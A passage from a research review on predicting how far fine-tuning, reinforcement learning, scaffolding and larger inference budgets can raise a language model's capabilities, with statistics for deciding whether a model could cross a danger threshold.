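If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this probability is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.08% when p is 0.01%.

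### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators could estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, by sampling k answers and checking for a success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They usually sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If a model gets one of 10 answers right, its pass@1 is 1 − 9/10, or 0.1. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. This estimate is right on average for any k up to n. Putting 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 would instead give 0.41, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

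A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model always solves 10 of 100 problems and never the others, while a second model solves each of the 100 problems one time in ten. Both have a pass@1 of 0.10, but the first has a pass@64 of 0.10 and the second 0.999, so reinforcement learning can reward correct answers on far more problems with the second model.

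Pass@k cannot measure how much a model knows when answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such as WMDP-Bio, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 0.99. The measure works better for tasks like programming, where a wrong solution rarely passes all the checks.

### Evidence that training makes existing successes reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results, in percentages, from one experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

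| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first drop in pass@256 on the test problems was only about seven problems and could be due to chance. By step 450, the drop had reached about 43 problems. Some of the later drop may come from overfitting, since pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test problems.

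The trained models also solved few problems that the originals could not. Given repeated attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

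*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller check of 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The original model had solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in factual recall. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. They then checked how often the right answers to test questions the models had first got wrong had appeared in 128 samples before training.

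| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share of questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Given 256 attempts, the untrained models nearly matched the trained ones, so training had mostly made facts already stored in the models easier to retrieve. This is strong evidence that rare successes before training predict success after it, because the training never rewarded the tested facts.

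However, Yang and colleagues found that the most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model mostly got right. The model made many more attempts during training and found some of the correct answers, and rewarding those answers made them common. Training barely changed accuracy on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models began at only 4% to 5%.

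The gains also depended on the grader. When the grader accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose by two points instead of 16. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording could therefore lead an evaluator to underestimate both pass@k and how much training can improve the model.

### Evidence that training can add successes

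The order of training stages may determine whether reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They applied reinforcement learning to some checkpoints directly and to others after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

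After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning refined those solutions instead of finding others.

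This does not refute Yue and colleagues, because a higher pass@32 does not show that the original checkpoint would have failed with 256 attempts. In many of their comparisons, the original model took the lead only with a similarly large number of attempts. Their mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so a separate supervised stage cannot explain why they solved fewer problems afterwards. But the pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect.

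Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, tracked pass@1024 while training a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways to solve problems and then becomes more reliable at using them. But they describe these discoveries as dormant abilities, and think that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining.

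The evidence from AI agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained to use tools solved 81% of one set of information-retrieval problems within 64 attempts, compared with 77% for the untrained agent. The trained agent solved five problems that the untrained agent didn't, and failed one that the untrained agent solved. If each difference were equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

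The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new, because even before reinforcement learning a model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability. For a forecast, it matters more whether pass@k predicts the result of training when k is small enough for evaluators to run.

### How well pass@k predicts the result

The most direct test is in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which used more than a million GPU hours. The researchers gave Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B many kinds of supervised fine-tuning, then trained the resulting versions with GRPO. One set of experiments varied the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of passes through them, and the other varied the choice of examples, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. The researchers measured the outcome as average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

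Up to eight passes through the same supervised examples gave a better score than two passes before reinforcement learning, but a clearly worse one after it. Rising loss on held-out validation examples was a warning sign that the model was overfitting, even while its benchmark score was still improving.

The table shows how well three measures, taken just before reinforcement learning, predicted how the versions would rank by final score. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations calculated on ranks instead of scores.

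| Measure | Llama, varied amount of training | Mistral, varied amount of training | Llama, varied examples | Mistral, varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Validation loss cannot be used to compare versions trained on different kinds of examples, because it also reflects how closely the validation text resembles each version's training data. Pass@64 does not have this problem. Among versions trained on different examples, a line relating pass@64 to final scores, fitted to half of the versions, predicted the other half's final scores with an R² of 0.92 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.58 and 0.73 for pass@1.

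These are among the best results for any predictor that does not require a trial run of the later training. Each final score was the best from several runs and checkpoints, which is closer to what a determined attacker would obtain than a single run's score. But the correlations cover versions of the same model, tested on the same benchmarks before and after training, so they do not show that pass@64 would rank models from different developers or predict success on a different task. A third model, Qwen3-4B, reached nearly the same final score whatever supervised training it had received, so there were almost no differences to predict.

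Bansal and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. They found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally did better after training, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, but they gave no correlation coefficient. Most of the checkpoints came from successive stages of the same pretraining, so the amount of pretraining might have predicted the results as well as pass@k did. The researchers also left out runs on early checkpoints that failed to improve, which probably makes the relation look more consistent than it is.

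As in Duan's study of single problems, a higher starting score did not reliably mean a larger gain. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a four-billion-parameter model on the same data as the smaller model. It started with a higher score on MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain considerably.

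### When a model has the parts but not the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether component skills also predict the result of training. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, the first operation turns 48213 into 82134, and the second then turns that into 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations, with at least one of each kind.

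Qu taught three small models the two operations separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples that combined them. Each copy attempted each of 150 test problems 64 times before receiving the same GRPO training.

| Model and number of combined examples | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.452 |
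| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 0.751 | 0.893 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0 | 0 | 0.476 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 100 | 0.548 | 0.633 | 0.979 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 300 | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 300 | 0.192 | 0.533 | 0.868 |

All nine copies performed the separate operations almost perfectly, so a test of those skills could not have predicted which would improve. Such a test could also miss copies that would improve. Other copies had learned only the first operation separately but had seen 300 combined examples, and they scored close to zero on the second operation by itself. Their pass@64 on combined problems was between 0.02 and 0.09, and training then raised their pass@1 to between 0.17 and 0.40.

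Nine copies, including these last three, solved at least one test problem before training. Ranking them by their pass@64 before training puts 35 of the 36 pairs in the same order as their final pass@1, a tau of 0.94. Ranking them by their pass@1 before training gets 34 pairs right. With 64 attempts per problem, pass@1 also measures rare successes fairly precisely, so the higher k added almost nothing here.

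Gemma without combined examples is the important exception. Before training, it failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet it reached a pass@1 of 0.476 afterward. Qu later found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If a model can sometimes solve only 0.3% of problems, a random set of 150 will contain none of them about 64% of the time. An evaluator looking for rare successes may therefore learn more from trying many different problems than from making more attempts at a few.

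### A theoretical barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that improving much on the base model can, in the worst case, take an impractical number of attempts. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of rewards needed to make that answer reliable grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. This number is manageable when α is one in a thousand, but not when the model guesses at random among V possible choices for each of N tokens, because α is then only 1/V^N.

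The likelihood quantile extends this to a whole set of questions. For an error rate of 5%, it is the value 5% of the way up a list of the base model's probabilities of answering each question correctly, sorted from lowest to highest. The number of reward queries (checks of whether an answer is correct) needed to bring the average error below 5% grows roughly as 1 divided by that value. If the base model does no better than guessing on the hardest 5% of questions, and each answer has 20 tokens with ten choices per token, the number is on the order of 10^20.

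Rewarding each correct step lets the model find the first token, keep it and then search for the second. This takes on the order of N × V queries, or 200 in this example, instead of V^N. Someone who can check intermediate steps may therefore be able to train a model to do much more than its pass@k on complete answers suggests.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Training changes only a final linear layer, while the features that feed into it stay fixed.
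- Each question has exactly one correct sequence of tokens.
- Some setting of that layer would score every correct next token above the alternatives by a clear margin.
- The model receives a reward only for a complete correct answer.

Real fine-tuning can change every layer, and most problems have many acceptable solutions. The lower bound also describes the hardest tasks that fit these assumptions, and in real tasks, practice on easy problems may help far more with hard ones. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that reinforcement learning can efficiently overcome a base model's gaps, but an evaluator can't use it to set an upper limit on what a particular model could learn.

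### What repeated sampling can miss

If a model fails n independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is about 4.7% after 64 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Training can involve many more attempts than an evaluation. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, each step used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers, or 230 per training problem. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 68% chance in 230, even if it doesn't improve during training.

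Sampling also becomes expensive when tasks are long. Testing an agent 64 times on each of 100 tasks takes 6,400 attempts, and someone has to grade them all. If one attempt costs $10, the evaluation costs $64,000 before grading. Checking whether an attempt would work could be even harder for a dangerous task such as a laboratory procedure.

Evaluators could instead start the model partway through a task. Qu proposes giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes from different starting points. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, independently of the others. It would finish the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, but would finish from the start of the eighth stage one time in eight. Comparing starting points can show which stages hold the model back, although multiplying the stages' success rates may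 be misleading if errors in one stage make later stages harder.

Finally, training may combine skills in ways that no earlier sample showed. Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Qu describes, taught a model separate functions and then used reinforcement learning to teach it new combinations of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could also solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and with unfamiliar arrangements of the steps.

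Other experiments found less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning but usually failed problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only when the earlier supervised data had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. So when evaluators know that a model can do every step of a dangerous task but have never seen it complete the whole task, they cannot yet reliably predict whether reinforcement learning would teach it to combine the steps.

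## Scaffolding, later methods and the highest score a model can reach

Studies of fine-tuning usually report the result one team got with one method. After a model's release, many people may work on it with their own data, software and budgets, and how dangerous it can become depends on the best result any of them gets. A set of tests that predicts an ordinary result well may be much worse at predicting the best one.

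### Typical and maximum performance

In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished typical performance, what people do from day to day, from maximum performance, what they can do at their best. Klehe and Anderson explain in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) that people show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best and have to sustain the effort only briefly. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so differences in ability should explain more of the differences in performance.

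Klehe and Anderson tested this on 138 people who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on two computer retailers' websites. Under maximum conditions, people tried harder, and effort explained less of the differences in performance between people, while knowledge and skill explained more.

The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the two. A test could therefore correlate at 0.5 with one and at zero with the other. A real test's two correlations rarely differ so much, but the meta-analysis confirms that ability predicts maximum performance better than it predicts typical performance.

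For a language model, an ordinary prompt and a single attempt give something like typical performance. The maximum is the best result anyone gets with any training data, scaffold and number of attempts. An employer can see something close to a person's maximum in a short test, but a model's maximum depends on methods that people may not have tried or even invented yet.

### The best of many attempts

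If one fine-tuning run has probability p of scoring below some level, then n independent runs all score below it with probability pⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so someone who keeps the best of many runs soon becomes likely to get a high score. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Number of runs | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that at least one run is two standard deviations above the mean |
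|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | nearly 100% |

Repeated attempts can also change which of two models looks more dangerous. Suppose one model's runs average 60 points with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average 57 with a standard deviation of 5. With ten runs each, the second model's best score is higher on average, at 64.7 against 63.1, and with 100 runs the gap widens to 69.5 against 65.0. A battery that predicted every model's average perfectly would therefore rank these two in the wrong order by best score. An evaluator would also have to predict how much each model's runs vary, which most studies do not report.

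Part of a best score may come from luck in the choice of questions. If that luck accounts for half the variance between runs, the best of ten runs would beat the average by only about 0.8 standard deviations on new questions. On the other hand, runs by one team with one recipe probably vary less than runs by many people with different recipes, so an evaluator who measures the spread in-house is likely to underestimate it.

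*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the ordinary use of a model. Its researchers estimate how likely each test query is to bring out an unwanted behaviour, then use extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest of many draws, to forecast the risk from the far larger number of queries that a model receives after release. The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. It would not cover somebody who finds a better way to bring out the behaviour, because their attempts come from a distribution that nobody has sampled.

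### The same weights under different scaffolds

Better scaffolding can raise a model's score without any further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains and for those from cheap fine-tuning. The compute-equivalent gain is

gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improvement through more pretraining. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20, and the fine-tuning cost only about 0.1% as much as the original training.

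Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. An agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the usual cost per problem. Using a second program to pick the best of 100 solutions had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the cost. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other teams' papers and have little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. For example, training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill but no gain on many other language tests.

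The table shows more recent results for single models under a weaker and a stronger scaffold. All the tests are on software engineering.

| Model | Test | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 46% | 55% |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96% | 98% |
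| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96% | 97% |

The first result comes from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whom Starace (2026) cites in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The second is in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which also mentions a public leaderboard where one model's score differed by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. The other three are from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the earlier test.

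The small differences in the last two rows are weak evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering, because models that already solve 96% of the tasks have almost no room to improve. The scaffold still made a clear difference to Inkling, the weakest of the three models. It also affected Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another, so a fixed token budget would cover twice as many tasks with the first.

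Starace's own experiment tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Five models answered questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches and reading files. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. A second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third had the model write a full plan before starting. Starace had published a prediction in advance that more capable models would have smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds. On the harder questions, though, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the five models, at 28 percentage points.

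That figure leaves out attempts that a software fault disrupted. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, which may account for some of the gap. The prediction still failed, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### What scaffolds do to rankings

If a better scaffold added the same number of points to every model, a battery could still rank models correctly. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. In it, changing the scaffold made score forecasts worse but left the models' ranking stable.

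Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a much less even picture across 22 benchmarks. They measured how far two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The results ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Adding tasks hardly helps when scaffolds disagree. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

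reliability = V / (V + W / s)

V is the variance between models in their average score over all scaffolds, W is the variance that arises because different models do better with different scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds tested. If V and W are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three. In that case, even perfect predictions of the models' averages would correlate at only √0.5, or 0.71, with their scores under a single scaffold. On one of the two leaderboards studied, most benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, so the estimates for single benchmarks are rough.

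Ruan and colleagues' forecasts of agent scores from simple benchmarks have the same limitation, because each forecast applies only to the scaffold that produced the agent scores it was fitted to.

### Larger budgets at the time of use

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' scores rise with more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. The team, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was correct. The team also included existing results from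 two cybersecurity tests.

Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token budgets, and some were still rising at the token limit. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each generation by more than the last. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, but an attacker may have no way to check answers. In that case, the scores without feedback are the better guide. The study used only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so the curve for that benchmark is imprecise.

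More tokens do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which a much larger token budget brought one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, so an evaluator could reasonably have blamed the limit, and could only check by raising it.

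### Testing agent skills before post-training

Developers turn a base model into an agent through post-training, which is any training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Ordinary scaffolds are built for post-trained models, and base models often produce garbled commands in them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASAP, a method that tests base models as agents without changing their weights.

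ASAP presents the task as a document for the base model to continue. The document begins with the first three steps of an attempt by an instruction-tuned model, which show the format without giving away the solution. The base model then writes the next thought and command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model repeats itself or submits before editing anything, it gets one hint.

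Six base models solved 7% to 38% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 4% to 39% with another. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. On 100 of the tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when the document was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it was in the mix of plain text and tags that Qin and colleagues chose. An evaluator using only JSON would have concluded that the model had almost no skill as an agent.

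Qin and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (ASAP) | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The four models kept their order after fine-tuning, but that would happen by chance one time in 24, and Qin and colleagues call the result only a consistency check. The last two models are nearly tied in both columns. With the other scaffold, Gemma4-26B was slightly ahead of Qwen3-30B before fine-tuning, so one of the six pairs would have been in the wrong order. The two weakest models gained about 12 points, while the two strongest gained about 3.

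Full post-training by the developers had much larger effects. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 scored 34% and 38% with ASAP. The developers' finished versions scored 49% and 74% in an ordinary scaffold. Because the scaffolds differ, these figures do not measure exactly what post-training added. Still, the gap between the two models grew from under 4 points to about 25, which nobody could have forecast from the base scores alone.

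### A ceiling estimated from 7,000 models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the highest scores that post-trained models have reached in practice on each of six benchmarks, given the compute used to pretrain the base model. They used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, released between 2022 and 2026.

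They fitted the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed, as an S-shaped curve:

observed ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, L is the distance from there to its highest level, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted the curve with the pinball loss, which adds 0.98 for each point by which a model's score is above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it is below. Raising the curve slightly therefore lowers the total loss by 0.98 per point for each model above it and raises the loss by 0.02 per point for each model below it. These effects balance when 2% of the models are above the curve, so it runs near the top of the data, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle.

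To test whether the curves stay accurate over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to the models from each of the first three periods, and checked it against the models from the next period. The coverage error is the share of later models on or below the curve, minus 98%. The table shows the estimated ceilings for 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute and how well the curves fit later models.

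| Benchmark | What it tests | Observed ceiling | Coverage of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Error within 2 points |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Error within 2 points |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Error within 2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Error within 2 points |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Too many above the curve at first |
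| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Too many above the curve, which kept rising |

An error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because coverage can't exceed 100% and so can be at most 2 points too high. If coverage is 2 points too low, 4% of later models beat the curve instead of the intended 2%. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the S-shaped curve had an error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show whether a curve holds for a model larger than any before it.

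Base models already score close to the observed ceiling on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A base model's direct score is therefore a fairly good guide to what ordinary post-training will achieve on a knowledge test, but a poor one for mathematics. This is mildly encouraging for tests of dangerous knowledge. But the models' developers mostly had no reason to train them on one specialised subject, and a model near the ceiling of general post-training might still learn a lot from a few hundred million tokens of virology text.

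### Why an observed ceiling is not a bound

The curve marks the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, so one model in fifty is above it. If scores at a given level of compute are normally distributed, that percentile is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 models is on average 3.2 above it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues chose the percentile because they wanted the level that a competent team can expect to reach, and the highest score in a group tends to rise with the number of models in it, even when the models are no better. The curve therefore doesn't show what a safety evaluator wants to know, which is the score that the luckiest or most skilled team could reach.

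The percentile also limits the effect of outliers on the estimate. One derivative of Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH and 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best scores were 36% and 8%. Leaked test questions could explain these scores, though Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Ignoring one such model is sensible when estimating what most teams can achieve, but if the scores were genuine, they would be the most important result in the collection for judging danger.

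The curve also reflects only what people have tried. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit could be higher if a better recipe is rare in their data, and that a new kind of recipe could raise the limit at the same compute. Their scores all come from one standard testing procedure, so the scores don't include any gains a better scaffold would have produced.

### How a forecast goes out of date

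Zhang, Jin and colleagues also estimated how the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters changed between the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. For that amount of computation, the curve that ignores dates gives a mathematics ceiling of 54%, so an evaluator who relied on it could underestimate a recent model's ceiling by 40 points.

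Much of this rise comes from better base models, since a 13-billion-parameter model from 2026 has different weights from one made in 2022. The rise therefore overstates how much any one model's ceiling has moved. But the ceiling for fixed weights can also rise. People write better scaffolds, as the two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate, and they can afford more attempts and tokens as computing gets cheaper. They also invent training methods, and they can use newer models to write better training examples for an old one.

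Newer models can help an older one without changing its weights. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 28% of 100 tasks when it started from scratch and 42% when it continued from three opening steps written by another model. The higher score therefore required another model that could write a good opening.

Researchers could measure this drift directly from the leaderboard data. Llama-3-8B has between 113 and 197 derivatives in each of the four periods, all from the same original weights. They could track the 98th percentile of these models' scores over time, although the estimate would be imprecise because it depends on the best two to four models in each period. A steady rise on a benchmark would show roughly how soon a forecast for that kind of task needs repeating. If a repeated forecast shows that the ceiling has risen, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict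 access, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

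## From a correlation to a decision about a threshold

A developer that sets a danger threshold wants to know whether fine-tuning would take a model past it. A test battery can lead to two kinds of error. A miss, or false clearance, occurs when the evaluator clears a model that fine-tuning would take past the threshold. A false alarm occurs when the evaluator flags a model that would have stayed below it.

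Even a very good battery can miss a lot. Suppose fine-tuning would take one model in ten past the threshold. An evaluator flags the tenth of models with the highest battery scores and clears the rest. If battery scores and fine-tuned scores follow bell curves, the results are:

| Validity of the battery | Dangerous models missed | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 7.5% |
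| 0.8 | 44% | 4.9% |
| 0.94 | 24% | 2.7% |

With a validity of 0.94, the evaluator would still miss about a quarter of the dangerous models.

### The Taylor-Russell tables

Psychologists worked out this kind of calculation for employers long ago. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing what share of the people an employer hires will do the job well. The answer depends on the test's validity, on the cut-off (which determines the share of applicants hired) and on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would do well:

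share of hired who succeed = P(score above cut-off and good performance) / P(score above cut-off)

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives an example in which half of all applicants would succeed, the test has a validity of 0.35, and the employer hires the top 20%. About 70% of those hired then succeed, instead of 50%. That might please an employer who can tolerate a few poor hires, but an evaluator who may allow hardly any misses needs a test with much higher validity.

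Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. With a validity of 0.8 and one dangerous model in ten, flagging the top 30% instead of the top 10% reduces the share of dangerous models missed from 44% to about 10%. But 70% of the flagged models are then false alarms.

A low error rate among cleared models may reflect how rare dangerous models are more than how well the tests identify them. If only one model in 100 is dangerous and the evaluator flags the top 1%, the same battery misses 62% of the dangerous models, yet only 0.6% of the cleared models are dangerous. Clearing every model without testing would be wrong just 1% of the time.

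Evaluators can also require a low score on each of several tests. Thomas, Owen and Gunst extended the tables to this case in 1977. In their best-known example, two tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 with the outcome. If the same correlations held for tests of AI models, and 60% of models were safe and 20% scored low enough on both tests to be cleared, 97% of the cleared models would be safe. However, the rule would clear only about a third of the safe models.

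### The margin below the threshold

The tables describe groups, but a developer usually has to decide about one model. Put battery scores and fine-tuned scores on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a model with battery score x, the expected fine-tuned score is rx, and actual scores spread around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the threshold is T, the number of spreads between the forecast and the threshold is

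z = (T − rx) / √(1 − r²)

On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. To keep the chance of a miss at or below 1%, z must be at least 2.33, so the expected score must be below the threshold by

margin = 2.33 × √(1 − r²)

The last two columns show the share of all models that such a rule would clear when the threshold is one or two standard deviations above the average fine-tuned score.

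| Validity | Spread | Margin | Cleared if T = 1 | Cleared if T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 2% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 59% | 90% |

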